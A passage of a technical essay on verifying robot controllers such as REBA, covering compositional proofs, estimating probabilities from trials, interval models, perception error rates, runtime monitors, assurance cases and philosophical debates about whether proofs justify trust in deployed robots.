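Conner and colleagues use two checks for this problem. Before synthesis, a program tests whether the controller could force the environment to violate the assumptions. After synthesis, an auditor searches the graph of the finished supervisor for dead ends, for breaches of the rules on how actions start and report results, and for loops from which no path leads to the goal. If it finds any, the software does not install the supervisor. Passing the audit doesn't prove that the robot will finish, because the supervisor could still stay forever in a loop that has an exit.

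They recommend a different specification, which accepts either reaching the goal or an endless series of failed actions. In six comparisons across four kinds of task, it was the only version that always produced a usable supervisor, as long as the designers left out the pending flag. It guarantees that the robot reaches the goal if the failures eventually stop. REBA's robot, which retries the same grasp forever with a jammed gripper, would also satisfy this specification.

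### How far proofs of parts combine

Proofs of separate parts can be combined if each part guarantees what the next one assumes. For example, Dennis and colleagues proved that a searching rescue robot sends a message whenever it finds a person, and that a lifting robot eventually believes it has freed the person if it receives such a message. So if every message arrives, whenever the searcher believes it has found someone, the lifter will eventually believe that the person is free. The checker never has to explore the two robots together, which keeps both models small.

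Dennis and colleagues also combined their method with a proof about physical movement. Loos and colleagues had proved that cars never collide if they accelerate only at a safe distance from the car in front. Dennis and colleagues proved that their cruise-control agent accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. Together, the proofs rule out collisions as long as the agent obeys the other rules in the movement proof and the car calculates the safe distance correctly.

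A designer can attach probabilities to theorems of this kind. Suppose AJPF proved that the office robot finds the book if the book is in a library and searching that library works. In the 12-state chain, both conditions hold with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the robot finds the book with probability at least 0.81. Dennis and colleagues name theorems with probabilities for sensors and actions as a goal for future work.

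The assumptions must not depend on the agent's own choices. One theorem about the lifting robot assumes that whenever the robot intends to free a person, it will eventually believe the rubble is gone. A robot that formed the intention but never lifted anything would make this assumption false, so the theorem would still hold. Conner and colleagues found the same loophole in their supervisors.

Probabilities for separate parts must also hold in every situation in which the whole system uses them. Suppose designers measure a grasping success rate of 0.9, but test only books that the robot found at the first attempt. Books that it finds only on the second search may be harder to reach, so that it grasps them successfully half the time. The robot that searches twice then delivers the book with probability 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.081 × 0.5 = 0.77, not 0.802. Under a theorem like that of Neary and colleagues,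 the designers would have to use the lower rate of 0.5 throughout, which would give a valid bound of 0.45, far below the true value.

Checking a controller in parts is more reliable for finding errors than for ruling them out. For their largest warehouse example, Yang and Holvoet replaced the full check with 11 smaller ones, each covering either a single robot or one delivery per robot. The smaller checks took 25 minutes instead of more than 7 hours. Yang and Holvoet prove that any error found this way is also an error in the full system, but they do not prove that the full system is correct if the smaller checks find no errors.

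None of these researchers checked a planner with defaults together with a POMDP. Gwendolen programs use a simple kind of default, since they treat whatever the agent doesn't believe as false, but AJPF doesn't handle probabilities. PRISM and Storm do, but the programs that Izzo and colleagues, and Yang and Holvoet, translated for them have no ranked defaults or belief states. The survey by Kwiatkowska and colleagues includes no such case, but it isn't meant to be complete, so someone may have done it elsewhere.

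For the office with one textbook, the planner would be fairly easy to include in the model, because it mainly has to keep a record of which of the four places the robot has ruled out. The 16 possible records combine with the 272 detailed states to give 4,352 states. While the robot's hand is empty, its next plan depends only on this record and the room it is in, so the designer would have to run the answer set solver at most 64 times. The executor is harder to include because of its belief states. A designer could replace each of the executor's actions with a few measured or computed probabilities, such as the chance of missing a book, and obtain a larger version of the 12-state chain.

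To compute those probabilities, the designer would need a model of the world that is separate from the executor's POMDP and includes states in which the book is in another room. The executor's policy and belief updates would stay the same. A checker could then calculate the probability that the executor wrongly concludes, within a given number of steps, that it is holding the book when the book is in another room.

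## Do the verified models describe the real robot?

The verified models describe the real robot only as well as their probabilities match how its wheels and camera behave in its building. Designers have to measure that match, because no proof can establish it. The calculations so far assumed figures such as "a move works with probability 0.85", and any error in such a figure carries over into every result that depends on it.

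### Estimating a probability from trials

REBA's designers collect these figures in a training phase, which they normally run once. The robot attempts an action many times, and an external sensor or a human observer records what happened. In *REBA*'s example, a robot in cell c1 tries ten times to move to cell c2. It arrives eight times, stays in c1 once and ends up in c3 once, so the model's probabilities for these outcomes are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1.

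Ten trials are weak evidence. For eight successes in ten, the 95% Clopper–Pearson confidence interval for the success probability runs from 0.44 to 0.97. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated experiments. If the true probability were at the lower end, eight or more successes in ten would happen only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, eight or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time.

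Suppose a designer requires the robot to reach the next cell within two attempts with probability at least 0.95. With the estimate of 0.8, the probability is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, so the requirement appears to hold. The intervals give a different picture:

| Successful moves | 95% interval for one move | Probability of arriving within two attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.44 to 0.97 | 0.69 to 0.999 |
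| 80 of 100 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 0.91 to 0.98 |
| 800 of 1,000 | 0.774 to 0.824 | 0.949 to 0.969 |

Even 1,000 trials are not quite enough to settle the question, because meeting the requirement takes a success rate of 0.776 per move and the estimated rate is only slightly higher.

Rare failures take many trials to rule out. If an action fails with probability q, then n trials all succeed with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. For q = 0.01, that probability drops below 5% at n = 299, so a designer needs about 300 trials without failure to support a failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. A limit of one in a million, as for the stairs, would take about three million trials. An outcome that happens 5% of the time also has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten trials. Its estimated probability would then be zero, and the executor would treat it as impossible.

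Sridharan and colleagues also simplify how they collect the statistics:

- They consider one causal law at a time. When they measure moves between cells, they ignore whether the robot is holding a book.
- They average the results for different cells.
- They measure two rooms separately only if they expect the rooms to differ, so an unexpected difference stays hidden.
- They assume that the probabilities stay the same after training. *REBA* leaves worlds that change over time to future work.

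The first simplification is common in robotics and lets designers reuse the figures on other robots and in other tasks. Averaging can be more harmful. Suppose moves into three of a room's cells succeed 95% of the time, but a raised sill at the door cuts the rate for the fourth to 35%. The average is 80%, so the model gives the robot a 96% chance of getting through the door within two attempts. The true chance is 58%, and the robot has to cross that sill on every trip to another room.

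### Verifying with intervals

A designer can put the intervals themselves into the model. Kwiatkowska and colleagues call such models uncertain, or robust, Markov models. The checker computes the worst and best results over all probabilities that lie within the intervals and add up to 1. In the ten-trial example, the robot ended up in c3 once, which gives an interval from 0.003 to 0.445. If c3 were next to the stairs, the worst case would include a 44.5% chance of going there on each move.

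The Markov chain for the textbook task shows what this does to a whole controller. Suppose the robot found the book in 90 of 100 test searches and grasped it in 90 of 100 attempts. Each success rate then has an interval from 0.824 to 0.951. If the designer keeps the probabilities for the book's location fixed, the results are:

| Outcome | With single probabilities | With intervals |
|---|---|---|
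| Delivery, one search per room | 0.729 | 0.61 to 0.81 |
| Wrong "not found" report, one search per room | 0.090 | 0.044 to 0.158 |
| Wrong "not found" report, two searches per room | 0.009 | 0.002 to 0.028 |

If the interval contains the true rate, the robot that searches twice is now certain to meet the requirement that wrong reports happen in at most 5% of tasks. For the robot that searches once, the checker can no longer determine whether the requirement holds, although the single figure of 0.090 had made the violation look clear.

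Intervals also require more data, because a guarantee about the whole model holds only if every interval is right. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use the union bound, under which the intervals share the permitted 5% chance of error. To show a failure rate below 1% in each of the office's 16 cells, a designer would therefore need 574 trials without failure per cell, or more than 9,000 in total. The number of trials helps explain why Sridharan and colleagues average.

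For an executor that acts on beliefs, the computation grows too. When the sensor's error rates are intervals, the same history leads to a whole set of possible belief states. In an example from Scarbro and Mangal, a system's belief that it is in state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It then receives a reading that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest possible new belief is:

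0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

The highest belief in the range is about 0.87. Scarbro and Mangal use such ranges in a shield, a component that blocks an action unless it is safe with at least a chosen probability under every belief in the range. If an action is safe only in state 1 and the threshold is 0.6, the shield blocks it because the lowest belief is below 0.6. If the shield used the midpoint of each interval instead, the belief would be 0.73 and it would allow the action. REBA's controller could apply the same test to its commitments and pass a statement to the planner only if the lowest belief is at least the threshold.

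The exact set of beliefs becomes too complicated to compute after a few steps, so Scarbro and Mangal enclose it in a simpler, larger set. This keeps the guarantee but blocks some safe actions, and it was practical for their smaller models but not for the largest. A second version, which samples beliefs, needs less computation and handled larger models, but it doesn't provide the guarantee. Both versions assume that the designer knows the movement probabilities exactly, whereas REBA has to estimate those too.

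### What REBA's experiments measured

Sridharan and colleagues tested REBA in simulation and on two wheeled robots. In one set of simulations, the robot knew its own position but not the object's. They compared REBA with a POMDP that covered the whole building and was limited to 50 actions per task, and averaged 1,000 trials for each building size. REBA succeeded more often and needed fewer actions, and its advantage grew with the number of cells. In another set, with 10,000 trials per data point, they compared REBA with a version that had no defaults and searched the nearest place first. The defaults reduced the number of actions considerably.

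The simulations test how well REBA plans when its probabilities are right, because the simulator generated the robot's movements and sensor readings from the same training statistics that the controller used. If the real robot's moves worked 60% of the time but the training phase had produced a figure of 80%, both the controller and the simulator would have used 80%. A thousand trials determine a success rate near 95% in the simulator to within about 1.5 percentage points, but this margin does not account for errors in the training statistics.

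The physical trials don't share this problem. Sridharan and colleagues ran 50 trials with one robot on two floors of a university building, including 15 rooms on one floor, and 40 with another in three rooms arranged for a robot butler. For each robot they report 15 paired trials, in which REBA and a purely probabilistic planner had the same starting position, target and object locations. The 1.64-fold difference in delivery time mentioned earlier comes from the first robot (p = 0.0023). With the second, the probabilistic planner took 2.3 times as long as REBA, also a statistically significant difference. The probabilistic planner split the problem into a hierarchy of smaller POMDPs to cope with the size of the building, so it was not a naive baseline.

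These trials are good evidence that REBA delivers objects faster than that planner. They are much weaker evidence of its reliability, because Sridharan and colleagues report how long the physical deliveries took but not how often they succeeded. Even 50 successes in 50 trials would only have supported a failure rate below about 6%.

Neither robot picked anything up. The first held out its gripper and asked a person to put the object in it, and the second had no arm. In one trial, the second robot went to the kitchen for a bag of crisps but returned with chocolates because someone had given it the wrong bag. It inferred that the person had made a mistake and went back for the crisps. This trial shows replanning well, but it can't be used to estimate the chance that a grasp succeeds, which the model of the textbook task requires.

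None of the experiments tested the formal claims. A robot whose detailed model violated refinement could still deliver objects faster than its competitor. The researchers examined their hypothesis that REBA increases confidence in correct behaviour only qualitatively, by discussing example runs. Testing the commitments directly would have taken little work. At four commitments per delivery, the 90 physical trials would have produced about 360, and an observer could have recorded which were true. If each had a stated probability of 0.99, about four should have been false. Eighteen false ones would have suggested that the actual probability was about 0.95.

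### Turning a vision system into probabilities

The robots in these trials recognised objects with models learned from images. Many newer robots use neural networks, which are too complicated for a designer to describe with logical rules. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) treats such a network as a black box and measures its errors. Its example is TaxiNet, which estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from camera images. The researchers ran TaxiNet on 11,108 test samples and built a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network reported each state when the aircraft was in each true state. Dividing each count by the total for its true state gives the probability of each report in that state. A model checker can combine these probabilities with a model of the aircraft's movement.

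For the office robot, the same procedure would produce the function O. The procedure works if the true state in the model determines how likely each error is. Suppose the camera finds a book 98% of the time in a bright room and 60% of the time in a dim one, and half the test images come from each. The matrix then gives a detection rate of 0.79, and a model that treats repeated tests as independent predicts a probability of 0.21² ≈ 0.04 that two tests both miss the book. But both tests take place in the same light, so the true probability is the average of 0.02² and 0.4², which is about 0.08. In a dim room, it is 0.16.

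Errors can depend on the environment, so *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate probabilistic model for each environmental condition. Errors can also depend on what the robot is doing. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) sets separate error bounds for different states, because a single bound would be too pessimistic. Both methods can distinguish only conditions that the designer thought of and collected data for.

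Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, construct interval models that are provably conservative and test them on automatic braking in a driving simulator. A more cautious model discards the probabilities and records only which reports are possible in each state. This is safe, but Scarbro and Mangal show that it can block too many actions to be useful. It would be useless for the office robot, because a camera that can miss a book could never rule out any room.

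A new controller may take the robot to different states more often, which does no harm if the designer estimated the error rates separately for each state. A new building may also change the error rates themselves, for example because the shelves are darker. Scarbro and Mangal intend their intervals to give some protection against this, but the width of a confidence interval reflects only how much data the designer had. With 10,000 test images instead of 100, the interval would be about a tenth as wide, but darker shelves would change the error rates just as much.

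Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, therefore add a test in the new environment. They build an interval model from data and use a model checker to compute a bound on the system's safety. They then collect new data and use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the new error rates lie within the old intervals. This gives a nested guarantee that, with a certain confidence, the system is safe with at least a certain probability.

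Suppose the office robot found the book in 90 of 100 tests in the first building, giving an interval for its detection rate of 0.824 to 0.951. In a second building, it finds the book in 16 of 20 tests. If all detection rates were equally likely before these 20 tests, the probability that the second building's rate lies in the first building's interval is 0.30. If the robot had instead found the book in 18 of 20 tests, the same success rate as in the first building, the probability would be only 0.66, because 20 tests are too few to confirm a match. Starting with a wider interval would make it more likely to contain the second building's rate, but would weaken the safety bound.

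In two simulated case studies, the method distinguished the original environment from altered ones. Peper and colleagues recommend summarising a whole model by the median of the confidence values for each state, since states with little data would otherwise dominate. But the median can hide a serious problem. If the camera fails in the cell beside the stairs and works as before in the office's other 15 cells, the median hardly changes.

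### Plans written by a language model

Some newer robots get their plans from a large language model instead of a logic program. Such a model can interpret loosely worded requests, but its plans may contain impossible steps. A simple simulator can check a finished plan, as it can for REBA's planner. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) runs such a check while the model is still reasoning. The paper's system pauses the model at words like "wait" or "alternatively", has it write out its current plan and passes that plan to a standard plan validator. If a step breaks a rule, the system reports the violation to the model. If the plan is valid, the system stops and uses it, because Xu and colleagues observed that several models sometimes found a valid plan and then replaced it with a wrong one. The system produced valid plans more often than the same models did in a single attempt.

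The validator catches errors relative to a formal description of the task. For the office, it would reject a plan to grasp the textbook in the kitchen if the description placed the book in the main library. It would accept these plans:

- a plan to fetch the book from the main library, when the book is really in the auxiliary library
- a plan to fetch the wrong textbook, because the system matched the request to the wrong object
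- a plan that goes through a locked door, when the description has no rule about locks.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover errors in translating the request, omissions in the model, or failures of perception and movement. They also assume that actions always work and that the robot can see the whole state. An accepted plan is therefore shown to work only in the abstract model from the assumed starting state, which is roughly what satisfying REBA's Proposition 2 shows.

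A validator can't establish the other half of that proposition, that the planner finds a plan whenever a short enough one exists. When a language model fails to produce a valid plan, one may still exist, so the robot would need a complete planner as a fallback before it could justify reporting failure.

### Policies that robots learn

A designer could also replace the executor with a neural network that turns sensor readings directly into movements. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, survey ways to check such learned policies:

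| Method | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Finite models of the robot and its surroundings | Almost any requirement about behaviour over time | The model is rarely faithful and quickly becomes too large |
| Computing all states the robot can reach | The robot reaches a target and avoids unsafe states | Versions that track sets of states work mostly for small simulated systems with accurate, noise-free models |
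| Certificate functions, whose values show that the robot stays in a safe region or settles at a target | Safety or stability | A learned certificate may be wrong until a solver checks it |
| Monitoring during operation | An error is happening or about to happen | No guarantee before the robot starts work |
| Searching for a failure | A specific run breaks the requirement | Finding no failure proves nothing |

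REBA's models belong in the first row, which has attracted less research than the more scalable methods. Many verification tools for neural networks handle only fairly simple networks. Robots increasingly use transformers and diffusion models to produce movements, which most current tools can't analyse, although researchers have begun to address this. For long tasks in realistic surroundings, Manganaris and colleagues consider verification during operation the most feasible approach, even though it may offer only probabilistic guarantees for short periods. Monitors have already worked on real one-armed and two-armed robots.

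A learned executor would not make REBA's planner any harder to verify. The designer could measure how often it completes each abstract action from every relevant starting state, then use the lower ends of the confidence intervals for those success rates in a theorem like that of Neary and colleagues.

### Checking the assumptions while the robot works

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, note that perfect models of a robot and its environment do not exist in practice. A runtime monitor checks whether the model's assumptions still hold while the robot is working. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), the designer should specify the following for each assumption:

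- the assumption itself
- the signal that the monitor reads, and how often
- the rule for deciding that the assumption no longer holds
- the response and its deadline
- who confirms or resolves the problem.

Suppose the office robot's model assumes that at most 15% of moves between cells fail. A monitor could count failures in each batch of 50 moves and stop the robot for inspection if there are 15 or more. If the assumption is correct, each batch has at most a 0.5% chance of triggering a false alarm. If a worn wheel raises the failure rate to 40%, the monitor has a 95% chance of detecting the change within one batch. If the rate rises only to 25%, the chance of detection within one batch is 25%. Over 10,000 moves at a failure rate of 15%, the monitor has about a 65% chance of raising at least one false alarm. A lower threshold would catch smaller changes but stop a healthy robot more often.

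REBA could monitor some assumptions using results it already computes. For example, the zoomed POMDP assumes that the book is in the room. Two full sweeps rarely miss a book that is there, so two negative sweeps suggest that this POMDP is the wrong model. The controller could then stop the search and report to the planner that the default has probably failed.

When the planner finds no plan, the controller could also check the robot's history for inconsistency by running the logic program again with the history but no goal. If this run has no answer set, as when the robot records a false sighting and later corrects it, the robot should report that its information is inconsistent, not that the goal is impossible. If the run does have an answer set, a report that the goal is impossible has better support, although this check would not detect a jammed gripper.

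Nenchev and Sotiriadis (2026), in *Monitoring autonomous persistent surveillance missions using invariance*, tested a monitor on a real robot that patrolled a labyrinth. The monitor needs no access to the robot's control software. It assigns each part of the labyrinth an uncertainty value, which falls when the robot observes that part and rises otherwise. It then checks the system against invariants, which are sets of values that the system should never leave if it works as modelled. Computing one invariant for a large area is hard, so before the mission the researchers compute a small one for each part, and the monitor checks all of them during the patrol. They prove that, under certain independence assumptions, these checks give the same answer as the full invariant would. For the office robot, a similar monitor could track how long ago the robot last checked each room and warn the planner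 when an old observation of a book is no longer reliable.

Some problems develop gradually. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists repeated replanning, longer task times and declining grasp quality as signs that a robot is losing its safety margin, even if no single event counts as a failure. REBA's robot with the jammed gripper, for example, would replan repeatedly.

Monitors can also fail, for example when their information is out of date, their thresholds are wrong, or they send so many warnings that people ignore them. An alarm about the stairs is useless if it comes too late for the robot to stop. A monitor may also share a fault with the software it checks, as could happen in Safe-ROS, where both used the same laser scanner. Similarly, if the monitor for failed moves relies on the robot's own estimate of its position, it may count a failed move as a success when that estimate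 is wrong.

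## Does a proof of correctness justify trust in a deployed robot?

A proof of correctness justifies trust in a deployed robot only if there are also good reasons to believe the assumptions that connect the proof to the robot. The argument from proof to trust has four premises:

1. The specification captures what people want.
2. The model describes the robot and its surroundings accurately enough.
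3. The proof is sound.
4. The robot runs the program that the researchers verified.

If all four are true, the robot does what people want with at least the probability the specification requires, and they are right to rely on it. But a proof alone doesn't show that the specification or the model is right, and a designer can't settle these two matters permanently. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* asks whether the robot understood the request, whether its actions had the intended effects, and whether its internal picture still matches reality, and the answers can change with every task.

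### Specifications that miss the point

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, describes a program for factoring a number C. The specification requires two numbers A and B with A × B = C. Someone proves the program correct, gives it 14, and gets back 1 and 14. Requiring that neither number be 1 still allows −1 and −14. Smith concludes that a proof of correctness shows only that two formal descriptions agree, and that computer scientists should call it "relative consistency".

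The office robot's specification has a similar gap. If "delivered" means that the textbook is in the office, a robot that carries the book through the office on its way to the kitchen satisfies `F delivered`, because the formula only requires the book to be there at some moment. The designer could require the robot to have put the book down, but would then have to specify where it should be put.

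Such gaps are simple but important. In a column that egdaylight quotes, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson writes that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". This may be partly because engineers of critical systems already remove most other errors.

Mistakes can also arise when a robot turns spoken requests into formulas. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, finds that automatic translations into formal languages are mostly well formed but often have the wrong meaning. For example, a robot told to keep away from the stairs might produce a formula that applies only until it makes its delivery. A proof that the robot satisfies this formula would be correct, but it wouldn't show that the robot stays away from the stairs afterward.

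Smith still considers such proofs very useful, because preparing one forces people to state their model explicitly and exposes many bugs. For example, working through an empty-handed move reveals the faults in REBA's definition of refinement. A specification is also much shorter than the program it governs, so people can inspect it more thoroughly. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann expects this inspection to become the main human task as AI systems take over the proving. Trust would then rest mostly on the specifications and the surrounding assumptions.

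### Models and the world

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack. The moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. Smith uses this case to show that a proof would not have revealed the error, because the program did what its designers' model required and that model did not allow for the moon.

Logic has a precise theory of how programs relate to models, but according to Smith, nobody has a comparable theory of how models relate to the world. Simulations, including REBA's, don't fill this gap because they also run on a model. Smith therefore puts more weight on experience with a system in its real setting, and calls a proof "at best added insurance".

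This argument shows only that a proof cannot establish a model's accuracy. The model may still be accurate, and other evidence may support it. How much evidence a designer needs depends on the domain. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a recent criticism of proof-based AI safety, objects that some proposals would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology, but an office with four rooms is far easier to model than a human body.

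The people in the office are harder to model. In *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), the logician Jon Barwise distinguished a correct program from a correct computer system, which has to do its job in the real world with real users. A model of the system may have to include what users believe and want, and Barwise thought modelling the solar system was easy by comparison.

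The most ambitious defence of proof-based safety is Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They propose that AI systems come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a checkable certificate. To the objection that the world is too complex to model, they give three replies:

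- A world model can include its own uncertainty, which then weakens the guarantee by the right amount.
- An AI system dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must operate in a world that is predictable enough to model.
- Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a model makes them explicit.

The second reply hardly helps in the case of the office robot, which could fall down the stairs even without a plan. The third is correct, but explicit assumptions can still be false, and a trial in the real building requires fewer assumptions.

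The first reply is the most useful here. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and verifying the system against every behaviour in the set. A designer modelling the office could assume that anyone may move the textbook at any time. No robot could then guarantee delivery, since someone might always take the book away just before the robot arrived. A proof that the robot stays away from the stairs could still hold, because its route doesn't have to depend on where people put books. Very cautious models are therefore better suited to proving that a robot is safe than to proving that it will complete its task.

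Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple formula for model error. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and someone has proved that the robot meets a specification covering n steps. The robot then meets it in the real world with probability at least:

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For a 100-step delivery and a target of 95%, ε must be no more than about 0.0005. If the model lists the possible outcomes of each step, the designer can check it by watching for unlisted outcomes. Supporting that value of ε with 95% confidence takes about 5,840 steps without one, or 59 complete deliveries. But 59 deliveries without a failure would support a 95% success rate without a model or a proof.

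The proof becomes worthwhile when the designer reuses the model. The same 5,840 steps support every other 100-step task that the designer verifies with the model, even an untried one, as long as it consists of the same kinds of step in similar conditions. Direct testing would need another 59 deliveries for each new task.

### Proofs about physical machines

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer raised a more basic objection to verification in *Program verification*. He argued that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a causal system, which people can know only through observation. Since observation never gives certainty, he concluded that completely reliable verification of programs is "not even a theoretical possibility".

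Barwise replies that the same is true of all applied mathematics. A theorem describes a mathematical model and applies to the physical world as far as the model fits. We therefore can't be certain that it holds of a physical system, but we can have a well-justified belief that it does. Barwise adds that models of computers fit better than most, because people built the machines and understand them well. Fetzer's objection is therefore weaker against the computer, its original target, than against the office robot's wheels and camera, whose behaviour depends on the floor and the light.

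Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, considers the argument valid only against someone who wants to abandon testing altogether. Developers of verified software don't. The operating system kernel seL4 has a full proof of its functions, yet its developers still test:

- code that the proof takes as an assumption
- configurations that the proof does not cover
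- whether the interface is what people intended
- speed and timing
- how the kernel works with other software.

Paulson also mentions researchers who found bugs in CompCert, a C compiler with a correctness proof, but only in its unverified parts. This is good evidence that proofs remove the errors they cover, and that the remaining errors are in the surrounding unverified parts, where tests can look for them.

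Tests alone would be a poor substitute for a proof. Someone who drives a car for an hour can roughly predict how it will handle a hill, but software, in Paulson's comparison, is like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Similarly, one particular history of observations might leave the office robot's planner without an answer set. Trials would probably never produce that history, but a proof about all histories would cover it. ARIA (2026), the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, makes the same case for verified software in cybersecurity, arguing that a proof eliminates whole classes of error instead of patching them one at a time.

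A proof can also contain mistakes. Barwise recounts a 1979 objection by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis that mathematicians read and test each other's proofs, but hardly anyone wants to read a long, boring proof about a program. The slips in REBA's rules and definitions, which were published in a journal, suggest that they had a point. Computer-checked proofs largely answer the objection, provided that the checker is reliable. Developers can make that more likely by reducing the amount of code that has to be correct, as they did with KeYmaera X, a prover for machines that combine software with physical motion. Creighton (2018), in *How to Create AI That Can Safely Navigate Our World*, reports that correctness depended on about 66,000 lines of code in the previous version and depends on about 2,000 in KeYmaera X, although the whole program is just as large.

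REBA doesn't meet the premise about deployed code, because its proofs concern a different program from the one on the robot. Even when the premise holds at first, a later update can make it false. Ammann points out that a customer or regulator who did not produce a proof needs good reason to believe that it is about the system in question. For a robot, the installer could refuse any version of the software that lacks its own certificate.

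Some recent critics argue that the limits of verification are fundamental. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) derives such limits from a relative of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young reports that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Like the undecidability theorems for belief programs, these results concern whole classes of problems and don't prevent a proof about one particular robot. Robots like REBA's also solve NP-complete problems whenever they plan, since deciding whether an ordinary answer set program has an answer set is NP-complete once a grounder has removed the variables.

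### Full guarantees or layers of protection

REBA falls short of the standard set by Dalrymple and colleagues, who want the world model to cover every effect that matters for the safety specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution. Zooming does the opposite by removing outcomes such as slipping through the wrong door. The office robot could still meet this standard for a narrow claim about the stairs, with a separate model that keeps those outcomes.

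No one has yet shown that the approach works for AI systems in open-ended settings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it as a priority but notes that verifiable world models "remain challenging to construct". ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple started, originally aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. By May 2026, Ammann considered timely international agreement on this less likely, and the programme had turned to tools that AI agents can use to produce verified software, hardware and control systems.

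ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to unexpectedly fast AI progress and the quicker feedback available in information technology. It doesn't report that world models had failed. Still, the programme's initial focus is now cybersecurity, where much of the system under study is itself software and the model can fit it closely.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, call guaranteed safe AI "speculative" and recommend a more cautious approach from traditional safety engineering. They use "assurance" to mean justifying the claim that a system will never, or only very rarely, cause certain harms, for instance at most once in a million demands. For the most critical systems, the limit is typically one in a billion. Testing cannot support such figures, so engineers also need to understand almost completely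 how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine learning, and they advise designers to trust learned components as little as possible and surround them with simpler guards.

REBA's planner is easier to justify on this view than many newer ones, because people can read its rules. Its object recognition is a better candidate for a guard that protects against its errors. A downward-facing sensor that cuts power to the wheels at an edge would protect the robot from the stairs even if the object recognition or the planner was wrong. But Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards must perceive the surroundings, for example to recognise a person, and so may need machine learning too.

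They also warn about failures in which every component works as its designers required. In REBA, for example, separate proofs about the executor, the controller and the planner could all hold while the robot falsely reported failure and gave up on a book that was still on its shelf.

### A proof inside an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. A proof can support one step of it. For the claim that the office robot falls down the stairs in at most one task in a million, part of a case might look like this:

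| Step in the argument | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The forbidden zone includes every place from which the robot could fall | Site survey, measured stopping distance | Someone takes the robot to another floor |
| The controller never orders a move into the zone when its position estimate is correct | Proof or model checking | An error in the specification |
| The edge sensor stops the robot if the estimate is wrong | Trials on the real stairs | Dirt or sunlight on the sensor |
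| The robot runs the verified software | Signed build records | An unrecorded update |

The layout shows a reviewer where the proof stops and where the designers should concentrate their tests.

Confidence in each part of a program doesn't justify equal confidence in the whole. Logan (2026), in *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic*, imagines a person who is 60% certain that each of two programs meets its specification. A third program runs one or the other, depending on the situation. Without further information, she should be no more than 20% certain that the combined program meets the combined specification, because by the union bound her two 40% doubts could add up to 80%.

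By the same arithmetic, 95% confidence in each of the four premises guarantees at least 80% confidence that all are true, and 99% in each guarantees at least 96%. If a designer has 80% confidence in the model and 99% in each of the other premises, the guaranteed minimum is 77%. Better trials in the building would raise that minimum more than making the proof completely certain, which would bring it only to 78%.

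These figures are lower bounds on justified confidence, since a robot may work well even though one of the premises is false. For very rare failures, however, a small doubt can outweigh the proof. Suppose a proof limits falls to one in a million tasks, but there is a 5% chance that one of its premises is false, in which case the robot would fall once in 100 tasks. The overall probability of a fall on the next task is then up to:

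0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005

This is about one in 2,000. To lower it to about one in a million, the designer would have to reduce the doubt about the premises to about one in 10,000, or add a safeguard that still works when the premises are false.

### The trust people feel

People's willingness to rely on a robot may have little to do with this evidence. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. Smoke then filled the hallway, an alarm sounded, and the robot pointed to an exit. All 26 participants in the main experiment followed it, although they could have left the way they had come in. In a smaller follow-up, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

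Explanations can increase reliance without making it more appropriate. Dzindolet and colleagues tested this in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), with a computer aid instead of a robot. In three studies, students decided whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with advice from the aid. They considered the aid reliable at first, but after seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted it even if it was quite reliable. Those who learned why it might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when this was unwarranted.

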